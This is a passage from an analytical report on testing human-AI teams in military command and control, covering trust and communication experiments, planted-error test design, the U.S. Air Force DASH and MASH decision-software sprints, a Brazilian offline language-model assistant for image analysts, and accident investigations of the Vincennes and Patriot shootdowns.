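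Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed how teams communicated. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) gave each of 30 teams one of three kinds of training, again with a person posing as the AI pilot. In coordination training, the pilot sent and requested information early throughout one practice mission. Calibration training was meant to lower people's expectations of the pilot while encouraging them to keep trying when it failed. The remaining teams had ordinary training.

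Teams with coordination training later sent more information for each request they made, photographed targets faster, and overcame more of the pilot's failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected this training to help mainly with equipment failures. One practice mission with a teammate who volunteered information was apparently enough to change how the others behaved. Designers could apply this finding by having software send crews the information they will need next, without being asked, during exercises.

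Calibration training kept people's trust in the pilot steadier, but their teams performed no better than those with ordinary training. This is further evidence that trust and calibrated reliance differ. McNeese, Demir and colleagues did find in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that trust was related to team performance, again with a simulated AI pilot. But a team whose pilot keeps making mistakes has reason to trust it less, so poor performance may be a cause of low trust as well as a result of it.

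### Delaying, cutting and corrupting the network

Warships have lost their data links at critical moments, and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of such a loss. When Cooke and colleagues compared 20 uncrewed-aircraft teams that communicated by either voice or text, recipients in the text teams took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. Track 1234 would fly about a nautical mile in that time. Voice teams scored higher on average in every mission, but the difference was not significant. Teams with shorter delays tended to perform better, but the experimenters did not control the delays, and good teams may simply read their messages sooner.

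In the experiment where some teams believed the pilot was a computer, the researchers also cut communication between particular members. They planned to measure SA by how the teams responded, following Cooke and Gorman's theory. The teams mostly failed to notice the cuts, which is partly why the researchers did not report the SA results. In text chat, a broken connection looks the same as a colleague who has nothing to say. With a display showing when each ship last made contact, the destroyer's crew could tell whether the link was down or nobody had a correction to send.

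A team that has learned from a shared display can still perform well after losing it. In an experiment on shared displays, teams were slower when they first had one, probably because it took extra attention. They performed better in later trials, even after the researchers removed the display, because they had learned about each other's tasks and goals. Teams that started with neither a shared display nor knowledge of their teammates' work never became very good. In the U.S. Army experiment, by contrast, seeing a partner's information brought no benefit, but those pairs played only three rounds and kept the same display throughout. A shared display may take extra attention at first and help later. If so, a crew should practise with the common picture in quiet periods and then without it.

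Corrupted information is a separate problem, because people may receive it on time and have no reason to doubt it. In a small 2007 study, six people played different roles in planning a long-range strike while researchers varied how consistent, timely and relevant their data were. Consistency affected the accuracy of decisions most, both by itself and in combination with timeliness. This result, which the researchers called preliminary, suggests that a crew may find two contradictory labels for one aircraft harder to deal with than a late label, although they can at least tell from the contradiction that something is wrong.

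These experiments measured performance much more than SA, so they give some idea of how a faulty network slows a team down but very little idea of what its members believe in the meantime.

### How few experiments resemble a command post

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) examined 54 experiments on human-AI teams. Games were the most common setting, and 34 paired one person with one AI. The person's job was often to accept or reject a recommendation, so many of these "teams" resemble the single operators studied in experiments on advice.

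Only seven of the 54 studies concerned aviation, military or space tasks. In three, one person taught drones how to move, landed a spacecraft in a game or maintained a spaceship. In two others, a pair of people worked with an AI to land an aircraft in an emergency or to find and destroy targets in a commercial video game. The remaining two involved reconnaissance photography, with either two people and one AI or one person and two AIs. These tasks are closer to flying a single aircraft than to running a fleet's air defence.

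Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments by features such as who led the team and how much members depended on each other. They identified five main types of team, and doubt that results from one type apply to another. An AI that recommends labels to one officer may need different qualities from one that passes messages among a crew, even if researchers call both teammates.

The review somewhat understates the amount of research. It included only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords, while much of the work on software pilots uses "human-autonomy team". It also stopped at April 2025, so it missed newer experiments with language-model agents that plan their own work. The experiments it did include were few, and none had both more than one person and more than one AI, whereas a cruiser's combat information centre has 10 to 20 people and many programs,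 all connected to other ships.

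## Exercises and operational tests with serving operators

Armed forces can test software on serving crews instead of students, at real consoles and in scenarios written by experienced officers. But they usually lack time, because crews cannot be at sea while they take part in a test. A week of testing may produce only a few dozen decisions, so test designers have to choose carefully what to compare and count.

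### People alone, software alone, and both together

Suppose a navy wants to test a program that labels tracks for the cruiser's crew. The obvious comparison is between crews with the program and crews without it. Crews without it should keep everything they use today, including their current displays and voice circuits, because almost any new product looks good next to a crew that has lost its normal equipment. A third condition, in which the program works alone, may seem pointless if nobody intends to use it that way. But without it the navy cannot tell what the crew adds. Imagine these results:

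| Condition | Tracks identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Crew alone | 80% |
| Program alone | 90% |
| Crew with program | 86% |

The first and last rows show that the crews gained six points with the program. The middle row shows that they also made the program's labels worse, presumably by reversing more right labels than wrong ones. This doesn't prove that crews should stop changing the labels. If they mislabelled some fishing boats but saved two returning fighters, the navy might reasonably prefer the 86%. Testers should therefore count dangerous mistakes separately from the total.

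Because crews improve with practice, half should start with the program and half without it. Each crew's two runs need different scenarios of similar difficulty, and each scenario should appear equally often with and without the program. Judges who decide whether a plan or an identification was reasonable should not know whether it came from a person or a computer. Experimenters can also include a condition with no advice, as Kahn and colleagues did in one of the nine conditions of their West Point experiment.

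Results from testing the program alone can also help operators judge when to rely on it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and noted that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined level of performance. An officer cannot know when to override a program if nobody has established when it tends to be wrong. They also warned that an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is overseeing the software. Their review excludes methods that use human subjects, so it does not assess how to test that oversight.

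### How many errors a test needs

A good program may make too few mistakes for a short test to show how people handle them. If it errs in 2% of cases, the chance that a test of 50 decisions contains no error is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36%

In more than a third of such tests, the crew would never see a wrong label, so the navy could not tell from even a very high score whether they would catch one. A test would need 149 decisions to have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label.

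Testers can solve this by planting errors. Suppose they plant ten and an operator catches all ten. It would be natural to conclude that this operator catches every error, but someone who misses a fair number could also be lucky ten times in a row. If m is the share of errors that the operator misses in the long run, the chance of catching ten out of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

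m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The operator could therefore still miss up to 26% of errors. Longer runs without a miss bring the bound down slowly.

| Planted errors, all caught | Share the operator could still miss (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A navy would need about 2,950 decisions to observe 59 natural errors from the program with the 2% error rate. Planting errors is much quicker, but it changes the crew behavior being tested. Ten errors in 50 decisions is ten times the program's real error rate, and after the second or third error the crew will know that it has to check. The laboratory experiments suggest that the dangerous case is the first failure after a long run of correct answers.

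Testers can avoid this problem by giving each of ten crews many correct labels and a single planted error, though this requires nine more crews than testing one. If all ten catch their error, the bound is still 26%, but it now applies to an average crew's chance of missing its first error, which is closer to what the navy wants to know. It also covers differences between crews, whereas showing ten errors to one officer reveals little about any other officer.

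As in any test of calibrated reliance, testers also have to count the correct labels that operators rejected. They should plant several kinds of errors, including plausible ones, because an obvious error, such as labeling a jet at 40,000 feet a "surface ship", tests almost nothing.

### Cutting the network, and asking the crew what they know

Ships lose their data links in real operations, so a test in which Link 16 always works covers only some of the conditions crews face. The testers could cut the link for some periods, delay its messages in others, and introduce a false label from another ship. They would have to test crews with and without the program under these conditions. A program that relies on the link may help when the link works and do harm when it fails, for instance by displaying an old identity as if it were current. Averaging the results over the whole test would hide this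 difference.

Testers also need to find out what the crew understood. Most American military systems go through a final operational test, the evaluator's last chance to find problems before the forces receive the equipment. Green, Armstrong and Mantua, in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe the measurement of situation awareness (SA) in these tests as inconsistent and rarely objective. Most measurements are questionnaires, which correlate weakly with mission performance. Testers cannot infer good SA from good performance either, because crews with poor SA sometimes succeed.

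According to Green and colleagues, if a system might affect SA but is not meant to improve it, the requirement can simply be that SA gets no worse, and well-tested questionnaires may be enough to check this. Most command and control (C2) systems are meant to improve SA. For these, the requirement should state which of Endsley's levels will improve and how, and the testers should use objective measures and compare the new system with the one it replaces. "Improves situation awareness" is too vague for a test to contradict, so the requirement should be more specific, such as "Officers will predict more accurately which aircraft will enter the carrier's zone."

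Objective questions such as those in SAGAT interrupt the work, which makes an operational test less realistic. Green and colleagues suggest asking them in a separate small test with only some of the participants, either in a simulator or in an excursion lasting less than a day. The missions in an excursion can be simpler, so that the testers know where everything really is. The rest of the operational test can then run without pauses. A navy could also move its planted errors to a separate test, as some would be hard to arrange with live missiles on board.

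A less disruptive idea uses reports that the crew would send anyway. Before an operation, commanders list the most important things they need to know, which the U.S. armed forces call essential elements of information. Testers could compare the crew's reports with the truth and calculate what share of the known items the crew reported, what share of the reports were correct, and how long the reports took. If the captain wants the identity of every aircraft within 50 miles, the reports about track 1234 test SA without an extra question. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the method. One likely weakness is that an officer may know something and not report it, or may pass on a label from the screen without understanding it.

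Workload and reliance are easier to record in an operational test. A short questionnaire at the end can measure workload, but people are tired and forgetful after a long mission, so Green and colleagues advise keeping the number of questionnaires low. To measure reliance, testers need a log of the program's advice, what the crew did and, where possible, what the crew thought beforehand.

### The Link 16 trials of the 1990s

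In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the U.S. Air Force tested a simpler kind of support than the AI in current experiments. It compared F-15s that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, over more than 12,000 sorties. Two to eight friendly fighters faced up to 16 opponents, by day and by night. A radar aircraft directed the F-15s whether or not they had Link 16, and the opponents' capability stayed the same, so the link was the main difference.

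In mock combat, fighters with Link 16 achieved a kill ratio about two and a half times as high as fighters with only voice communication. The improvement was similar by day and by night. RAND's *Network Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) describes it as almost threefold in its abstract.

The Air Force did not know how or why the link had helped so much, and the RAND study was an attempt to find out. Its researchers followed the network-centric argument step by step. They interviewed experienced fighter pilots and built a computer model that scored each condition on the quality of its information, how much of it the pilots shared, their awareness and their decisions. The fighters with Link 16 scored higher. RAND concluded that the link's effect was consistent with the network-centric argument and called for studies of more complex missions.

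The trials are strong evidence that a working data link helps fighter pilots win, because the sample was very large and the outcome was easy to count. They are much weaker evidence about SA, because the awareness scores came from a model and from interviews. Some of the model's inputs were only illustrative, including what pilots needed to know before they could use advanced tactics, and the model shows only that shared awareness could explain the result. Another limitation is that RAND did the work for the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which had helped to develop the framework under study.

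The comparison was also between a working link and no link, so it can't show what happens when pilots lose a link they have come to depend on, or when the link carries a wrong identity, which is the problem the destroyer's officer has with track 1234.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments with software that recommends decisions. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre or a radar aircraft. The Air Force has divided their work into separate decisions, such as whether an object is a target and which weapon to use against it, and each sprint in 2025 covered one of them.

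According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases. Software developers watch them, then spend two weeks writing programs to help them, testing the programs on similar scenarios and changing them in response to the operators' comments. The work takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and allies to take part but means that participants cannot use classified networks or data.

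| Event | Decision | People alone | With software, or software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can be done about an object | Baseline for comparison | Teams decided seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which course of action to take | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

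The first sprint had four company teams, one military software team, and battle managers from the United States and Canada. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account from the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports that software written in roughly a week made errors about as often as people did. Everyone did the baseline before using the software, so some of the gain in speed probably came from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster. The developers had also tuned their programs to scenarios much like the final one, so it is hard to predict how the programs would do in a war that began differently.

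In the second sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review one company's output. Software therefore has to rank the options and show only a few, which makes the ranking more important than the total number.

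The official account described the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of people. In one case, 70% of a program's recommendations were valid, and the developers could have raised this to more than 90% by changing one algorithm. Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team that ran the sprint, was more cautious, telling reporters that not all of the software's plans would work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes his remarks as pointing to subtle errors. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was that the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud.

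A tired officer could miss this kind of error, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target are all real and the plan would work on a clear day. A human planner would have thought of the weather without being told. But according to DefenseScoop, the Air Force had not given some of the programs any weather data, so the organisers were partly at fault.

Breaking Defense calculated that the software wrote plans about 400 times faster than people, but that figure excludes the time needed to check them. If an officer takes one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole job takes ten minutes and eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for staff to write three by hand. If checking takes more than about 95 seconds per plan, the staff save no time, although they have more plans to choose from.

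### What the 97% figure compares

DASH 3 produced the most widely quoted result. Six company teams and one military team worked with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain to write courses of action for tasks such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best of the tools. The tools were up to 90% faster, according to the official account on DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, which describes these results as initial.

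The 48% validity figure describes typical human output, while the 97% is the score of the best of several tools. Picking the top scorer raises the figure even when the tools are equally good. If seven tools each wrote 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being valid, the top tool would score about 93% on average. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 48% and 97%, so the best tool was almost certainly better than the operators at this task. It would be fairer, though, to compare typical human output with the average for all the tools, or the best tool with the best human crew.

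Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately taken the human operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unfamiliar data, because the real performance figures for weapons are classified.

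Ohlund argues that the data were new to the software too. People and programs received the same 20 pages or so of instructions and spreadsheets, and the people forgot some of it under pressure while the computers did not. This is a real advantage, and staffs do face unfamiliar problems in war. However, before the timing began, people at the company with the 97% tool had put all the data into a consistent form and translated the written parts for its program. A fairer test would give the operators the same prepared data or add the preparation time to the software's total.

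Weather was again partly missing because the simulation could not fully include it, so people announced its effects, for example by telling the players that an airfield had closed. The 97% therefore does not show that the tools could have dealt with weather data by themselves. Ohlund said on DVIDS that weather was not a primary focus, but in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, described it as an important part of the experiment and a problem for the crew to work through.

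Ohlund also reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant content. That is encouraging, but this definition doesn't cover errors like the infrared weapon in cloud, which was a real weapon in the wrong conditions. Even if 97% of plans are sound, an officer who receives ten has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of getting at least one unsound plan, assuming errors are independent. The officer would also see about 32 sound plans for every unsound one, and people tend to stop checking when errors are that rare.

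The speed figures also need care, because a 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two minutes, but Ohlund put the software's time at under one minute, a cut of about 95%. The two figures may cover different tools or different parts of the task.

The published DASH 3 results don't cover SA or how often operators noticed a bad plan. DASH 3 compared people with software, so it can't show how well the two work together. For DASH 2, researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork. The Department of War reported that the findings confirmed the value of AI, but it gave no numbers. In a later sprint, organisers could test with little extra effort whether crews notice a bad plan. They could take a valid plan, swap in an infrared weapon for a target under cloud, put the altered plan among nine good ones, and record whether the crew sends it on.

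### MASH and the problem of linked programs

In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force tested several kinds of software together at an event called MASH. Six companies and a military team built tools for the three decisions from the earlier sprints. One kind of tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added supporting forces and timing to make a complete plan. Each simulation linked three programs from different companies through shared software that passed data between them. Space Force members worked alongside Air Force battle managers, and four allied countries observed.

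Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, gave the most concrete account of the benefit. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, he says that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. His team had also had a week's practice by then. Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's leader for the event, saw the number and quality of the plans rise in the second week, possibly because the software had improved, the operators had more experience, or both. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that "initial trends" matched the earlier gains in speed.

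When programs are linked, errors in one can carry into the next, which was not a problem in the separate sprints. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and later ones cannot repair earlier mistakes, only about 73% of the final plans will be sound. At 97% each, it is 91%. An officer who sees only the finished plan may not notice that the first program misidentified the target, because the weapon suits the stated target and the tankers are in place. Richard and colleagues add that parts that each give a valid output can still conflict when joined. Testing each program separately would miss both problems, so a test of the chain should include an error planted in the first program as well as errors in the last.

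At MASH the operators were supposed to look for faults, examining the software's reasoning and reporting its limitations to developers who sat behind them. This is a sensible way to improve a program in two weeks, but it also makes people unusually critical, so a good record of catching errors there would not show how they would behave on an ordinary night watch.

The Air Force held another sprint in July 2026, with a mixed crew under a Space Force officer. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during a scenario, a useful test of whether people and software both detect that a plan is no longer legal. They also showed the crews and developers live measurements of each run. Frost concluded that a well-designed team of people and software can free some of an operator's attention, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no workload scores.

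### The organisers' case, and what operators reported

The people who run DASH do not claim it is an operational test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, while his squadron goes in expecting to discover something. The aim is to learn what software the Air Force should ask for and let companies see the work before they try to sell products for it. By that standard the sprints seem successful. For instance, they exposed the cloud problem after two weeks of coding rather than after a ten-year contract. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six company tools in DASH 3 was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

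Finney agrees that a new capability needs a baseline to show whether it is an improvement. The organisers also insist that a human will make the final decision. According to SIGNAL Media, Ohlund distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who helps to create the options, and one "on the loop", who receives options that a computer has already sorted and ranked and then makes some final decisions. Moving planners from "in the loop" to "on the loop" would remove much of the work through which they now learn about the situation. The sprints could measure whether planners would still understand the situation well enough to refuse a bad plan.

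Operators who spoke publicly were mostly positive. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who flies in radar aircraft, came to DASH 3 sceptical. Her trust increased when she found that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but in need of work. Frost told the Dayton Daily News that operators would have liked the tools the next day, though she added that they were not perfect. She also predicted that people and software together would outperform either alone. The published figures cannot confirm this because they do not compare people alone, software alone and the two together in one test.

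These accounts are useful because operators notice awkward features that a score would miss, but there are few of them, and most reached the public through the Air Force's press office. Rising trust is good only if the software is reliable enough to justify it, and Nguyen's description suggests that she still expected to correct it. Other operators have been less trusting. In earlier American tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, according to The War Zone, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced that it would put him in danger.

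### Brazilian analysts and an offline language model

In a small Brazilian Air Force study, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for image analysts, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures by comparing them with a long technical manual. The analysts cannot send secret images to a commercial AI service, so the assistant runs on a laptop with no internet connection. It searches the manual for relevant passages, gives them to a language model, and shows the source of each answer so that the analyst can check it.

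Four analysts (two officers and two enlisted) took a ten-question multiple-choice test on antennas and radio waves with the manual beside them. Dantas and colleagues gave the same test to three language models.

| | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10, 10, 10 and 8 | 26, 42, 23 and 15 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, answers with reasons | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, answers only | 8 | 23.7 |
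| DeepSeek-R1, answers with reasons | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, answers only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, answers with reasons | 5 | 7.4 |

The system tested by Dantas and colleagues matched the lowest score among the four analysts, who averaged 9.5, although they describe this as matching the human score. Its speed advantage shrinks when the model has to give reasons, which they consider essential for checking its answers. At 20.3 minutes, it was faster than three of the analysts but slower than the fourth, who got the same number right. With ten questions, a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 44% to 97%, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the models from each other or from the analysts. The models are small and fit on modest equipment, and newer ones would probably do better.

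The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the workload. Mental demand averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, effort 5.0, and the overall score was 4.2. These ratings suggest that the analysts could use some help, but they don't show that the assistant would provide it, because no analyst has yet used it in the study. Dantas and colleagues have so far measured analysts and software separately on one task, and only analysts on the report. They plan to have the same analysts write a report with the assistant and to ask about workload, usability and trust. If they also planted a few wrong passages or answers, they could find out whether analysts follow the source links when they are in a hurry.

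That test is complicated by the fact that the assistant changes with use. When an analyst gives an answer a thumbs-down with a comment, the assistant turns the comment into a rule for later answers. During development, one reviewer asked for numbered lists and soon got them. A comment about layout is harmless, but a mistaken comment about how to recognise a radar could spread to everyone who uses the same assistant. Richard and colleagues argue that a system which accumulates information in this way is no longer the one that was tested, even if nobody has announced a change. They recommend giving test results an expiry date and making a named person responsible for what remains uncertain. For the Brazilian assistant, that might mean repeating the planted errors every few months without telling the analysts which week to expect them.

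## Accident investigations of the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns

Accident investigators study crews who believed they were in danger and did not know anyone would later examine their actions, conditions that exercises can't reproduce. But investigators have no comparison group and see only the cases that ended badly. In the shootdowns by USS Vincennes, Patriot batteries in Iraq and USS Gettysburg, it helps to separate what the equipment showed, what the crew believed, and what their superiors had allowed beforehand.

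### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, reconstructs those minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes and logs.

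The tapes leave little doubt that the airliner climbed the whole way, stayed in its air corridor and answered IFF queries only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The Vincennes crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

| Distance from Vincennes | What the tapes recorded | What people on watch reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nautical miles | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, Mode III reply only | A possible F-14 with a military IFF code |
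| 25 to 22 nautical miles | A climb from 8,400 to 9,200 feet | One operator remembered a descent starting |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet, about 375 knots | 7,700 feet; 450 knots |
| 10 nautical miles, as the missiles left | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending |

The crew's misidentification of the airliner began with the way the IFF equipment accepted replies. The identification supervisor, who had a small separate display for IFF replies, selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the display kept accepting replies from the area around the airfield, because an operator had to move that area by hand. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, since the weather that day could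 carry signals unusually far. The ship's main computer, which matched each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on a voice circuit, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. Several people also remembered hearing an F-14 report from the ship's signals intelligence team, which denied making one. A single momentary reading had led to a label, a spoken report and what seemed to be confirmation. But one officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

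Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time one of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell from the desks. The crew radioed repeated warnings and took the lack of an answer as a further sign of hostility. The inquiry concluded that the airline pilots were probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and that it was unclear which aircraft the warnings were meant for.

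The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its operators judged that the plane was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and its captain, who noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat. The comparison is not entirely fair to Vincennes, because the airliner was not flying towards Sides, but it shows that people could read the data correctly at the time. The inquiry's timeline lists no message from Sides telling Vincennes that the aircraft might be an airliner.

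### The false descent and the reused track number

The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the senior officers informed by voice, was the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. Captain Rogers's air-defence adviser passed them on without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown a climb. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not display altitude. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

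Nobody has established why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The inquiry also considered a simpler error, that someone had confused range with altitude. The coordinator was reporting about once a mile. A range falling from 11 to 10 to 9 miles, if misread as thousands of feet, would look like a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate the crew reported. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

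That mix-up does not account for the 7,800 feet that several others remembered. According to the inquiry, one of these operators had apparently remembered a real altitude but placed it too early. The airliner passed through about 7,800 feet on its way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Others have blamed a reassigned track number. Vincennes first reported the airliner over Link 11, an older data link, as track 4474. About a minute later, Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131. Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. After that, anyone aboard Vincennes who entered 4474 would have seen the strike aircraft's altitude and speed instead of the airliner's.

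The official inquiry concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because no two aircraft on the link had shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out the theory, since a person can enter an old number even when the link is working properly. The timeline gives the theory some support. It records that a fire-control operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when the number already belonged to the distant aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, well above its real speed. The consoles used by the captain, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer did not record which tracks they had selected.

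The distant aircraft was above 11,000 feet when the operator selected it, so it does not explain a reading of 7,800 feet. Its track also left the cruiser's system 40 seconds later, either before the coordinator began reporting a descent or at about the same time. The coordinator also remembered that the airliner's track number had changed. The reused number may therefore have contributed to the false speed, but it is a weak explanation for the false descent.

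The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, thought that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and was not answering. He likewise argued that without the F-14 label, the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile".

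That earlier label came from a standing instruction to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, which Crist undertook to correct. The ship's staffing had also weakened its checks. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and also made him responsible for radio reports to the fleet. A less experienced officer took over as the ship's air-defence coordinator. The tapes show this officer pressing "engage" four times while the console was prompting for a choice of weapon, and another operator pressing a request button more than 20 times while waiting for authorisation. The regional headquarters that approved the engagement had no usable live data from the ship, so its approval added no independent evidence.

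### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both Tornado crew members and the F/A-18 pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the causes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two accidents.

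In the first Patriot shootdown, the system's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft.

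The battery also had poor links to the wider network, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion only by radio through another battery. The British board thought that a crew with a wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado or to wait. The crew had a "missile" label and no IFF reply. These appeared to support each other, but a missing reply is just as consistent with a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

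The second accident resulted partly from a safeguard that commanders introduced after the first. It happened in these steps:

1. Commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people time for a second look.
2. Radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
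3. The tactical director at the battalion gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
5. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. As it neared the expected position it turned on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18.

The safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had fired at an aircraft. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the director because there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

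He himself mainly criticises the Army. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States had built for nuclear war, when shooting down a friendly aircraft would have been a minor concern. The Army's original instructions for Patriot said not to use this mode, but the Army began to rely on it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, the Army then gave Patriot less experienced crews and trained them less. It taught crews to trust the system without question and drilled them in procedures instead of having them practise difficult judgements.

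Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning of problems like these. After the accidents, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The paper is unusually good evidence because he wrote it 11 years earlier, so hindsight could not have influenced it. But this is Hawley's own account of a dispute in which he took part, and it does not show how many of his other warnings failed to come true.

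The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's labels. However, Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, that crews still moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

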